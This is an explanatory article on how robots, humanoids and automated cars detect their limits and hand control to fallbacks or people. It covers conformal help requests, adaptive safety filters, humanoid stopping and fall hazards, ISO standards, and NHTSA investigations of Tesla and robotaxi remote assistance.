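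Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, dropped the assumption that the robot can carry out any plan. Their system draws several movements from the task policy and uses a learned model to predict the result of each. A vision-language model describes the predicted results in words and selects either the one that fits the instruction or "none of the above".

If one movement remains after conformal calibration, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a question, such as whether the block should go in the left or the right hole. If only "none of the above" remains, the policy probably cannot do the task, so the robot asks the person to correct the movement directly and later learns from the correction. Answering a question takes the person a few seconds, whereas guiding an arm takes longer and requires some skill.

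The researchers report a 30 per cent improvement in ambiguous situations over earlier systems without calibration. Their method still depends on a learned model's predictions, so if the model wrongly predicts that a block will drop into its hole, the robot may choose that movement without asking for help.

### A threshold that adjusts to its errors

KnowNo sets its threshold before the robot starts work. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) presents ACoFi, which adjusts its threshold during operation. This threshold determines when a learned reachability filter switches to its fallback.

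After each action, the filter compares the safety value it predicted with the one it calculates from the next camera image. It uses past errors to set a safety margin, which it subtracts from the next prediction. Suppose the filter requires a value of at least 0.1 and the margin is 0.5. An action with a predicted value of 0.55 is then adjusted to 0.05, which is too low, so the fallback takes over. Without the margin, the filter would have allowed the action.

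The designer chooses how often a prediction may be too high by more than the margin. With a target rate α and a learning rate λ, the tolerated error rate changes after each step according to

new rate = old rate + λ(α − error),

where the error is 1 if the prediction was too high by more than the margin and 0 otherwise. A lower tolerated rate produces a wider margin. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, each error lowers the rate by 0.04 and each acceptable prediction raises it by 0.01. The changes balance when there is one error for every four acceptable predictions, which is the 20 per cent target.

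This method does not require new situations to resemble old ones, as ordinary conformal prediction does, but it controls only the long-run average error rate. If the tolerated rate starts at 0.2, the observed error rate stays within 17/T of the target after T steps. That is 1.7 percentage points after 1,000 steps but 34 points after 50, so a robot could make many errors before the margin adjusts. Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee. The guarantee also applies to the filter's learned safety values, which may be wrong about real collisions.

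They tested ACoFi on two simulated cars. In the harder test, a car had to reach a series of goals using only camera images. Each controller had 25 runs of 1,000 steps, with these averages:

| Controller | Steps rated unsafe | Steps under the fallback | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 287 | – | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140 | 435 | 1.16 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.5 | 54 | 438 | 0.96 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.2 | 36 | 424 | 1.20 |
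| ACoFi, α = 0.1 | 20 | 463 | 0.80 |

ACoFi was much safer than the fixed threshold on this measure and reached a similar number of goals. However, with either filter, the car reached only about a fifth as many goals as it did without one. The learned value function also determined which steps counted as unsafe, so the table does not show how many collisions ACoFi prevented.

### Recovery deadlines

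A fallback or a request for help can also interrupt a policy that would have recovered by itself. *Body and Soul* (2026) cites evidence that unnecessary interventions can turn successful attempts into failures. Its own system intervenes only when part of the task stalls or the robot goes for the wrong object.

A filter can also avoid overriding a capable policy unnecessarily by giving it a deadline. *Filtering for Liveness* (2026) describes a filter for machines that may leave a preferred region as long as they return within a fixed time. Suppose a cart must return to its marked lane within 10 s of leaving it, and the fallback can always bring it back within 4 s. The task policy then has 6 s to return the cart unaided. If the cart is still outside the lane after 6 s, the fallback takes over, with just enough time to meet the deadline.

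For this to work, the filter must keep the cart where the fallback can return it to the lane within 4 s, and being outside the lane for 10 s must be harmless. This kind of deadline suits a robot that has wandered off its route, but not one that is about to hit a wall.

*Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) chooses when to switch from the policy to recovery by weighing how recoverable the robot is, how much recovery would improve on leaving the policy in control, and how abrupt the handover would be. The switch must happen while recovery is still guaranteed, and the software must not depend on the robot regaining that guarantee after losing it.

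Whether a robot can recover also depends on the help available. *RESCUE* (2026) defines recoverability by the chance that a particular intervention will succeed in the time that remains. If a jar will roll off a table in two seconds, even a correct alarm comes too late for a person who needs ten seconds to answer, but an automatic grasp may still save the jar.

*Recova* (2026) limits how long a robot can try to recover on its own before involving a person. Software checks every 10 s whether the robot needs to intervene in its task. If the robot has learned a suitable recovery, it gets one attempt of up to 50 s to restore the scene. If the attempt fails or the robot has no suitable recovery, the operator takes control.

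### Too many requests or too few

How often a robot should ask for help depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a question takes half a minute of someone's time and always prevents the mistake. Asking is then worthwhile when the chance of a mistake is above 10 per cent if the mistake would take five minutes to fix, or above 0.1 per cent if it would take 500 minutes.

By this standard, KnowNo's request rates are high for routine work. When a real arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, with a target of 75 per cent, it completed 74 per cent of tasks, compared with 38 per cent without help. But it asked at 58 per cent of steps and in 92 per cent of trials. The researchers had deliberately made the instructions ambiguous, so an arm with clearer instructions should ask less. If it does not, the person may start to answer carelessly, and the guarantee depends on correct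 answers. (A person who helps several robots can also become overloaded, a problem for robotaxi control rooms.)

A robot can instead have a limit on how often it asks for help. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of monitors for robot policies, describes ThriftyDAgger, a method in which the robot asks for help in unfamiliar or risky states while keeping to a limit on human interventions. A limit protects the person's time, but a low one may leave the robot without help when it meets many difficulties in a short period.

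A robot that asks for help too rarely is harder to notice, because nothing happens until it fails. Some monitors check for disagreement between several versions of a policy or several proposed actions. In Ahmed and Begum's comparison, disagreement among five versions of a policy predicted failure little better than chance, because the versions tended to make the same mistake. *RESETTLE* (2026) reports the same weakness in its own monitor, which may not react when the policy consistently misreads an instruction.

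Robots can also learn warning signs from people's past interventions. *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) trained a network on the moments just before people stepped in to correct a robot. When the network recognises such a moment, it switches on a learned correction without calling anyone. In new data from a marker-insertion task, it recognised just under half of these moments (17 of 36). The correction was active for 8.5 per cent of the time in autonomous operation, and a network that switched on at random for that share of the time would catch about three of the 36.

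A robot can also get help from another AI model. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes a robotics competition entry in which OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol monitored the robot's cameras for signs that the policy was stuck. GPT-6 Astra could then take control up to three times per attempt, for at most 900 actions each time. The monitor at first reviewed the previous 10 s, which was too short to reveal repeated failures, so the team extended this to 30 s. On one task, two monitored runs scored 0.67, compared with 0.17 for the policy alone. But Astra never took control in one of those runs, so the higher score is not clear evidence that its help made the difference.

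## Humanoid robots that fall when power is cut

A factory arm that stops to wait for help stays where it is, but a two-legged robot has to keep balancing while it waits, because only constant small corrections by its motors hold it up. Engineers call this active balance. ISO uses the term "actively controlled stability" for robots that need this control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power.

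The usual emergency stop creates a new hazard, because a walking humanoid can't catch itself without power. Locking its joints with brakes doesn't solve the problem. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), the report of a study group at the engineering association IEEE, warns that engineers must generally assume a locked pose is unstable.

Suppose an 80 kg robot has its centre of mass 0.9 m above the floor. If it falls flat, it releases an energy of

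E = mgh = 80 × 9.81 × 0.9 ≈ 706 J.

The chest in the factory example could absorb about 1.6 J before the contact force passed its limit, and the fall releases about 450 times as much. The floor and the robot's frame would absorb part of this energy, but even 1 per cent of it would be more than four times what the chest may absorb.

If a robot's joints lock while its centre of mass is 12 cm behind its toes, a push that delivers about 6 J can tip it forwards, because the centre of mass has to rise by only 8 mm. A rigid robot 1.8 m tall that is already leaning by 5° hits the floor about 1.3 s later, and its head lands at about 7 m/s.

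Many humanoids are smaller than this. The models that Prather and Keller surveyed average 66 kg and 163 cm, but some humanoids weigh nearly 200 pounds (91 kg), according to a Wall Street Journal report, carried by Mint, from a 2026 trade fair in Chicago.

### Ways to stop without toppling

In a controlled stop, the motors stay on until the robot stands still on both feet. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), a feasibility study, makes balanced standing the safe state. An emergency button or a light curtain (a row of beams across the open side of the work area) triggers the stop. If communication fails, a timer runs out and the robot stands still. It cannot move again until an operator has cleared the area and confirmed a reset.

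This robot also has a laser scanner that stops it in front of obstacles. The researchers leave the scanner out of their safety case because they have not established its performance level or its independence from the rest of the robot.

The existing rules on stopping fit robots that balance to stand poorly. An emergency stop must end with the power off, but a robot that halts and keeps balancing has made something closer to a category 2 stop, which leaves the power on. To switch off safely, the robot must first reach a pose it can hold without power.

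A walking robot usually has to take at least one more step before it can stand still. In a simplified model with all the mass at one point, the body slows down at a rate of gx/h while it is a distance x behind the foot, where h is the height of the centre of mass. A robot moving at speed v comes to rest exactly above the foot if it steps ahead by

x = v√(h/g).

The capture point is the spot where a moving robot must place its foot to stop in one step. For a robot whose center of mass is 0.9 m high, that spot is 0.30 m ahead of the center of mass at 1 m/s, 0.61 m at 2 m/s and 0.91 m at 3 m/s. A robot that can't step that far needs several steps to stop, and each one needs clear, firm floor.

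*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts whether a robot would stay safe if someone pressed the emergency stop button at that moment. The researchers ran it on a real Unitree G1, a small humanoid. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) adds a choice between stopping and a controlled fall, because forcing a robot to stay upright in the middle of a fast run can end worse than letting it fall.

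In simulation, this second system's stopping policy succeeded from 96.4 per cent of 179,650 starting states unlike those in its training, and failed from about 6,500. The software that predicts whether the robot can stop had a false-positive rate of 3.89 per cent and a precision of 99.78 per cent. If these figures cover the same starting states, the software identified only about two-thirds of the states from which the robot could have stopped. In the rest, it would trigger an unnecessary fall.

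A robot can lower its centre of mass by sitting or kneeling before the power goes off. At a height of 0.4 m, its potential energy is 314 J, down from 706 J, and it may not fall at all if it rests on enough points of contact. The motors need power throughout the movement, even if the main battery has failed. A small backup supply would be enough, since 1 kW for 2 s is about 0.6 watt-hours, but it needs separate wiring so that one fault can't disable both supplies.

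A robot that can no longer stay up can fold downwards onto its own footprint. This reduces the area in which it could hit someone, but its centre of mass still drops, so its joints must absorb most of the energy as they bend. In *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025), going limp with no motor torque produced the highest accelerations and joint forces of all the methods compared, with repeated impact peaks above 400 N.

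Other researchers have made falls gentler. *SafeFall* (2025) describes a network that predicts when a fall is unavoidable and then hands control to a protective policy. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) combines soft padding, which works without power, with a policy that uses the knees and arms to absorb the fall. The tests included a power loss while the robot was dancing. Both methods are designed mainly to protect the robot. A robot that throws out its arms to break its fall could hit a bystander whom a limp robot would have missed.

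The remaining option is to keep people out of reach of a fall. Prather and Keller give the example of a zone whose radius equals the robot's height, extended in the direction the robot is moving. When someone approaches, the robot would stand nearly motionless in a pose from which it would fall away from that person. Finding such a pose is difficult if people approach from both sides.

The zone must also allow for people who keep walking while the robot stops. Suppose a 1.8 m robot walks at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 s and takes another second to reach a stable stance. In that time, a person walks 1.76 m and the robot moves 0.6 m. With another 0.2 m for sensor errors and 1.8 m for the robot's fall, the robot must detect the person at least 4.36 m away. The factory arm with the same speed and reaction time needed 1.09 m.

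| Response | Power | Sensors | Software to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled stop, standing | For as long as the robot stands | Tilt, joint angles, foot contact | Balance controller |
| Step to a stable stance | Until the last step is complete | The same, plus the floor ahead | Balance controller and choice of footsteps |
| Sitting or kneeling | A few seconds, from a reserve if necessary | The same, plus the floor below | Lowering movement |
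| Collapse onto the footprint | None for padding, a short reserve for active folding | Tilt and joint angles | Fall prediction and folding movement |
| Keep-out zone | Enough for the stop it triggers | Reliable detection of people | Person detection and distance calculation |

A legged robot would need several of these measures, because a keep-out zone can't prevent a fall and a controlled stop may fail. Builders can also avoid the problem by using wheels instead of legs. Dexmate, a Californian company, puts the battery and electronics in a wheeled base, which keeps the centre of mass low. Such a robot can lose power without toppling, at least on level ground, but it can't climb stairs.

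### The ISO standard for balancing robots

Existing standards do not fully cover balancing robots in factories. According to the proposal for a new standard, which the British trade association MTA published in 2025, ISO 3691-4, on driverless trucks, excludes these robots. ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482, on personal care robots, does not cover industrial sites. A separate ISO draft for industrial mobile robots also excludes robots with actively controlled stability.

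Prather and Keller found only one standard that doesn't exclude legged robots, the American R15.08. But its stability tests check only whether a heavy or outstretched load could tip the robot over.

ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill the gap. Its draft covers balancing robots with any number of legs, wheels or arms, in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It does not cover household robots or robots whose speed and direction of travel are controlled solely by an operator. ISO will develop a separate second part on integrating these robots into finished applications.

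In June 2026, the standard was a committee draft at stage 30.20, the start of the committee's consultation. Development began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, published by Novanta, a component maker that takes part in the work. The standard still needs a wider ISO vote and final approval, and Mint reports that the expert panel expects to publish it by mid-2028.

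Robot makers have a large part in writing the rules. Tech Briefs (2025) lists employees of Boston Dynamics and Agility Robotics among the three leaders of the US delegation. These employees know how the robots fail, but their companies will have to sell robots under the rules they help write.

### What the IEEE study group found

*IEEE study group publishes framework for humanoid standards* (Oitzman, 2025) describes the work of a study group with more than 60 contributors. The group tried to define a humanoid but gave up because any definition was either too narrow or covered almost every robot with a human feature. It instead recommends classifying all robots by physical ability, behaviour and use.

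One of their example scales grades what a robot does after an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power:

| Level | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| 0 | All power goes off at once |
| 1 | Brakes remove energy from the robot |
| 2 | The robot curls up, whatever is around it |
| 3 | The robot observes its surroundings and moves to a safe state |
| 4 | The robot always moves so that a power loss would not endanger anyone nearby |

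Level 4 is the safest but rules out useful work. A robot that lifts an elderly person out of bed has to lean over them, so it can't always be in a pose from which it would fall away from them.

Prather and Keller argue that performance levels are not enough to ensure stability, because a humanoid can lose its balance even when every component works correctly, for example on a wet floor. They propose adopting a method used for road vehicles, in which engineers also look for hazards that arise without a malfunction. They also want standard tests in which robots walk on slopes, carry loads and recover from pushes.

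Such tests would make robots easier to compare, but the report acknowledges that they can cover only a few of the situations a general-purpose robot will meet.

The pain-based contact limits for factory arms assume a single arm on a stable base. Prather and Keller say the equivalent limits for humanoids are completely unknown.

The group's findings on human interaction come from 50 survey responses and 12 interviews. Respondents commonly thought that a human appearance leads people to overestimate a robot's intelligence, awareness and safety. Someone who believes a robot has seen them may stand too close to it. However, the survey collected opinions from experts and laypeople and did not measure how close people stand.

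### What makers claim and what others have checked

Agility Robotics has worked on stopping humanoids for longer than most makers, and its experience shows why the stop has to work without a radio link. Its *Built for the Real World* says that the company's humanoid, Digit, fell when communication with an early external safety controller failed. Agility then put a safety controller inside the robot and added a category 1 stop. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* describes the controller's functions as meeting performance level d. Agility still kept every robot it deployed behind barriers because it did not consider these measures enough to protect people nearby.

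In May 2025, Agility's product chief, Melonee Wise, said there were no "cooperatively safe" humanoids, meaning robots that can share a space with people without touching the same object at the same time. On 15 September 2026, the company unveiled Digit 5, which it says can do this without barriers. According to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), the robot detects people nearby and can stop or sit down to avoid a collision. It also uses lights and sounds to signal when it is about to move.

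Agility reports more than 65,000 hours of operation at customers' sites. Even if no dangerous failure occurred in that time, the rate could still be as high as one per 22,000 hours or so, at the 95 per cent confidence level, which is within the range of performance level a. The robots would need about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure to demonstrate level d by experience alone. Engineers normally calculate the level from component data instead, but those data do not measure how often a robot loses its balance. The earlier Digits also worked behind barriers, so their record is weak evidence of what happens when people walk past.

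An Agility executive complained that nobody can put 150 robots into a warehouse if each needs a 10-by-20 enclosure (presumably in feet, or about 19 m²). A circle with the 4.36 m radius from the earlier example covers about 60 m². People may use that floor when the robot is elsewhere, but a robot without barriers might stand still for much of the day in a busy aisle.

Digit 5 relies on Nvidia's IGX Thor computer to detect people. Nvidia says Halos, the robot safety platform it launched in June 2026, interprets sensor data and stops the robot when conditions are unsafe. The safety software and the task software run together and exchange information. This can prevent needless stops, but it also requires engineers to show that a fault in the task software can't disable the safety software.

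*NVIDIA releases Halos, a full-stack safety system for robotics* (Hernández Dalas, 2026) reports that the inspection company TÜV SÜD has certified Halos Core, part of the Halos platform, to a road-vehicle standard. TÜV Rheinland, another inspection company, was still checking whether the robot hardware and software were ready for certification. According to NVIDIA, the US accreditation body ANAB has accredited its inspection laboratory. Accreditation covers the laboratory's competence and impartiality, and does not certify the robots it inspects.

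Quartz (2026) reports that Agility and Nvidia plan to have this laboratory evaluate Digit before they seek final third-party certification. The order matters because Nvidia sells the computer that runs Digit's person detection.

Neura Robotics, a German company, makes an 80 kg humanoid called 4NE1. Its founder, David Reger, told the Wall Street Journal that if a knee joint stops responding, for example, the robot tries to recover its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself like a building in a controlled demolition. The idea is sensible, but whether it worked would depend on how the joint had failed, because a seized knee can't fold.

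| Design | Company's statement | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier Digits | Controller at performance level d, category 1 stop | Agility says a recognised laboratory passed it in a site-specific evaluation |
| Digit 5 | Safe near people without barriers | None reported at its launch |
| Neura 4NE1 | Collapses onto its own footprint | None reported |
| Nvidia Halos | Detects hazards and stops the robot | One part certified for road vehicles, robot platform under inspection |

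Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype* describes the laboratory evaluation as proof that Digit is ready for real-world applications, but also says that each such evaluation applies to one site. A warehouse with a different floor or more people would need its own assessment.

### Incidents in 2026

Makers of humanoids told the Wall Street Journal in mid-2026 that they knew of no case of a humanoid seriously injuring or killing someone. This is reassuring, but it depends on what people report to the companies. It also comes from a period when many industrial humanoids worked behind barriers.

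Videos made several less serious incidents widely known. In one, a humanoid kicked a small child in the stomach during a performance in China. Prada (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*, reports that engineers said the robot was working "as intended". If so, there was no failure of the kind that performance levels measure, and the missing protection was a barrier or a reliable way to detect the child. In another, a humanoid danced out of control in a restaurant.

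Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* (2026) describes two later cases. In a Chinese demonstration reported on 17 September, a robot kicked its developer and knocked the remote control out of his hand. He avoided a second kick and was unhurt. A stop button on the remote would have been out of his reach after the first kick.

In an electronics shop in Saratov, Russia, a customer pushed a humanoid, which then moved towards him and made kicking motions until staff stepped in. Video of the incident doesn't show whether the robot responded to the push by itself, followed a programmed routine or had a remote operator.

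These four incidents show that humanoids can hit people during ordinary demonstrations. Videos can't show how often this happens, because people share the dramatic ones and nobody knows how many hours the robots operate without incident. None of the incidents involved a robot falling on someone after losing power, so they give little evidence about the hazard that most concerns the standards committee.

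### Homes and remote staff

At home, a falling robot could trap a toddler or a pet, and nobody can expect a family to keep 4 m away from it. The closest existing standard is ISO 13482, whose new edition for service robots was a final draft in mid-2026. The new edition covers personal and commercial use, including physical contact between robots and people.

Remote staff could do some of the work in a home by taking over when the robot met an unfamiliar task. There appears to be little public evidence on how safely this works, such as how often staff intervene or what the robot does when the connection drops. Prather and Keller discuss remote supervision only in general terms. They expect a supervisor to mainly monitor the robot in predictable places, and to take an active part where people are likely to be present and the tasks are complex or new. Most homes are of the second kind. Prather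 and Keller also warn that this role is demanding and that a poor interface could overload the supervisor.

A remote operator can't react fast enough to keep the robot upright. If the video takes 0.2 s to arrive and the operator needs a second to react, only 0.1 s of the 1.3 s fall remains for the command to travel back. The robot therefore has to balance, stop and sit down by itself, including when the household's internet connection fails.

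## Cars watched by a driver and robotaxis helped remotely

A car whose automation fails can usually brake to a halt, but if it stops in a motorway lane or a junction, it endangers or obstructs the traffic behind it. Developers therefore rely on a person for situations that their software cannot handle. Some cars have a driver who watches the road from behind the wheel. Others send requests for help to an employee in an office, sometimes on another continent.

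The engineering association SAE International grades driving automation by how much of the driving it leaves to people. At Level 2, the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must watch the road at all times. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must take over when the car signals. At Level 4, the car needs no driver under its permitted conditions and must bring itself to a safe stop if something goes wrong. The driver assistance in Tesla's private cars is Level 2. Waymo, the leading US robotaxi company, classes its cars as Level 4.

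### Declaring a domain and enforcing it

The operational design domain of a driving system is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its developers intend it to work. They declare the domain by describing it, for example in the owner's manual, but if they do only that, the driver has to keep the system within it. They enforce the domain by making the car check the conditions and prevent the system from engaging outside the domain.

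In March 2019, a driver in Delray Beach, Florida, switched on Tesla's Autopilot on a road with cross traffic, which Tesla had not designed it to handle. About ten seconds later, the car hit a lorry crossing the road, and the car's driver died. Neither he nor Autopilot had braked. In its 2020 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) listed Tesla's failure to confine Autopilot to suitable conditions among the causes, along with the car driver's inattention and the lorry driver's failure to give way. Tesla maintained that such limits do not apply to a Level 2 system, because the driver decides where to use it.

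That position makes sense if the driver is always ready to correct the car. By contrast, General Motors lets drivers engage Super Cruise, which is also Level 2, only on roads the company has mapped, and a camera on the steering column checks that the driver is looking ahead.

But a map can't keep a driver attentive. When the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, rated the safeguards of 14 such systems in March 2024, it gave Super Cruise its second-lowest grade, "marginal", and rated Tesla's systems "poor". A map also can't show whether there is fog on the road. Location is one of the easiest limits to enforce because satellite positioning can establish it fairly definitely. Visibility is harder because fog and glare impair the sensors that have to measure it.

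### The 2023 recall

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, began investigating Autopilot in 2021 after Teslas hit parked emergency vehicles. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars, nearly all of its cars on US roads, to make drivers pay more attention. A software update made the warnings more prominent, added extra checks when drivers used automatic steering away from motorways, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings. The update still allowed automatic steering on roads other than motorways.

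NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes before closing the investigation in April 2024. It set aside about half, for reasons such as missing data or another driver being at fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's checks on drivers were too weak for a system that would operate in so many conditions. It then opened another inquiry into whether the recall had worked, partly because drivers could reverse some of the update.

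These counts show that many drivers failed to act when they had time to. Determining whether Autopilot is more or less dangerous than ordinary driving would also require the distances driven, which are missing here.

Drivers still appear to fall asleep in these cars. In September 2026, a congressman wrote to the US transport secretary about 43 videos, 17 of them from 2026, that seem to show people asleep in moving Teslas, according to CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers*. He asked whether NHTSA had tested Tesla's safeguards against drivers who cover the cabin camera or hide their eyes with sunglasses or a hat. Such videos cannot show how common the problem is.

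On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove past cones and flares on a closed Californian motorway and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reports that the driver told investigators he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving (FSD) engaged. FSD is Tesla's more capable Level 2 system, which also changes lanes and obeys traffic signals. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active. If it was, it failed to detect that the road was closed and that the driver was asleep.

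### How well people watch a reliable machine

Psychologists studied this problem long before cars could steer themselves. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) asked volunteers to fly a simulated aircraft while an automatic system monitored the engines and occasionally missed a fault. The volunteers noticed about four-fifths of the missed faults when the system's reliability kept changing, but only about a third when it stayed the same.

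Victor and colleagues (2018) ran a similar test with real cars. For half an hour, 76 people supervised a car that drove itself almost perfectly round a test track. The car then failed to avoid an object in its lane, and 21 of the drivers hit it, although they were looking straight at it. Telling some drivers about the system's limits did not prevent these crashes, and neither did reminders that kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. The drivers who crashed seem to have expected the car to react, and a gaze-tracking camera would have classed them as attentive.

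Drivers who have looked away also need time to understand the scene. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) measured how long 26 people in a motorway simulator took to resume control when there was no emergency. They typically took about 4.5 seconds if they had been watching the road and 6 seconds if they had been reading, but times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. At 70 mph, a car travels 140 m in 4.5 seconds and more than 800 m in 26 seconds. Gold and colleagues (2013) found that drivers who got 5 seconds' warning of an obstacle reacted sooner but less well than those who got 7.

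People in a simulator know they can't be hurt, so these times may not match those on a real road. But the test-track result suggests that better automation can make supervision worse. Suppose a system makes a dangerous mistake every 100 miles and its wary driver catches 99 per cent of them. One mistake gets through every 10,000 miles. An improved version makes a mistake only every 1,000 miles, but its driver has relaxed and catches 80 per cent. Now one gets through every 5,000 miles, twice as often as before.

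### When the cameras no longer see enough

FSD uses only cameras to see the road. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021 and added degradation detection software to recognise when the cameras can't see well enough. This software is a runtime monitor for one part of the operational design domain. NHTSA is investigating whether it recognises fog, glare and airborne dust, and whether it warns drivers in time.

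A warning has to come early to be useful. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s (67 mph) into low sun, and its cameras can't detect a stationary vehicle until it is 60 m away, which leaves two seconds before impact. If the system warns the driver at that point, and the driver needs two seconds to look up and brake, the car hits the vehicle at full speed. If the car starts braking by itself after half a second, at 7 m/s², it still hits the vehicle at about 16 m/s. The monitor has to respond to the poor visibility itself, before an obstacle appears. With 60 m of visibility, the car could stop in time from up to 25.7 m/s if it brakes by itself, but from only 18.2 m/s if it relies on the driver.

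NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024 with four crashes and upgraded it in March 2026, when it had found nine, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect that its view was impaired, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the impact. Tesla's records contained further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

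Tesla began work on an update to the monitor in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash and seven months after the crash happened. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla has also claimed that a new way of processing the camera signal eliminates the effect of glare, but in March 2026 NHTSA did not know which cars had the new processing.

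The upgraded investigation covers about 3.2 million cars. NHTSA suspects that there were more than the nine known crashes, because limitations in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search. The agency has not yet decided whether the cars have a defect.

In July, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla in which kinds of poor visibility FSD stays engaged, in which it hands control to the driver, and which it cannot recognise. Tesla must also give the time between detection, warning and handover, and state whether the car slows down beforehand. To establish what it calls the "operating envelope", NHTSA wants the greatest distance at which the system can detect an object in fog, smoke and glare. A developer would need nearly the same information to enforce a domain rather than only declare it.

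Enforcement would have drawbacks. If FSD handed over whenever the sun was low, drivers would find it a nuisance, as pilots would with a ground-avoidance system that activated too often, and might stop taking the warnings seriously. A handover in thick fog also gives control to someone who may see no better than the cameras. Slowing down first would give the driver and the software more time. Radar would also help, because it works better than cameras in fog. NHTSA has asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to what the company knew about the limits of cameras.

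A separate investigation covers more than 50 reports of FSD breaking traffic laws. Driving in clear weather on an approved road is still unsafe if the software runs a red light.

### Advice and remote driving

A robotaxi has no driver to warn, but it can stop and request help from a remote employee when it encounters something it cannot interpret. In remote assistance, the employee answers a question or suggests a path while the car controls its own steering and brakes. In remote driving, the employee operates the steering and brakes directly.

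In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote assistance staff. Six replied that these staff do not drive the vehicles. Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, compares its staff to the dispatchers who advise human lorry drivers. If nobody answers a lorry's request, it should still make a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the motorway, according to *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026).

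Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that the company had about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. When a car sends a request, an available agent answers within seconds and then returns to a common pool rather than watching a particular car. The tasks range from checking whether the cabin is clean to suggesting a path round an obstacle. The car can reject the advice. Waymo's letter gives the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested route because it had detected a cyclist about to enter that route.

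Waymo also has a tool that can move a stopped car forward at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle, to get it off a fast road. By February, nobody had used it outside training.

Tesla is the exception in letting its remote staff take direct control as a last resort, for example to move a car that is stuck in a dangerous place. According to Tesla's letter, the car enforces limits on this control. The employee can take over only when the car is stationary or moving at no more than 2 mph, and can then drive at up to 10 mph. The software also limits acceleration and checks the connection and the car's condition before it accepts commands. These limits amount to a small operational design domain for the remote driver, who cannot ignore them the way a driver can ignore the advice in an owner's manual.

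Remote help becomes more important when nobody in the car can take over. In September 2026, Tesla began offering rides in Austin, Texas, in Cybercabs, which are two-seat cars without a steering wheel or brake pedal. The next day, NHTSA opened an audit of the cars' compliance with safety rules (Condon, 2026, *Feds open probe into Musk's steering-wheel-free taxis*).

### Delay and licences

Markey published his findings in March. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, compares the time that information takes to travel in one direction between car and employee:

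| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst delay disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US staff | 150 ms | – |
| Waymo, staff in the Philippines | 250 ms | – |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms |
| Aurora, Tesla | – | – |

The senator's office cites research that a delay of 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous, and criticises the companies for each choosing its own limit on delay. The concern about delay is well founded for remote driving. If the picture takes 0.25 s to arrive, the employee takes 1 s to react, and the command takes another 0.25 s to reach the car, a car going 30 mph travels 20 m before it starts to brake. It travels 6.7 m at Tesla's speed limit of 10 mph, and 1.3 m at 2 mph.

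Delay matters much less when a car is stationary and waiting for an agent's answer. The connection to the Philippines adds a tenth of a second, while the agent needs several seconds to look at the scene and answer. The scene can change during those seconds, so the car has to check it again before it moves. The companies say their cars do this and stop safely if the connection fails. Markey's office replies that a car designed to stop when it loses contact must depend on that contact, and may not always be able to reach a safe place by itself.

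The senator also objects that Waymo's staff in the Philippines, about half of its agents, need only a local driving licence. Traffic rules differ between countries, and an agent may have to interpret them. Waymo answers that it trains these agents in US road rules, tests them for each type of request and leaves complex cases to a team in the United States. In 2025, the inspection company TÜV SÜD audited the programme and confirmed that it followed an industry guideline.

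### How often the cars ask

None of the seven companies disclosed how often its vehicles receive help. Markey's office argues that the public needs this figure to judge how autonomous the vehicles are.

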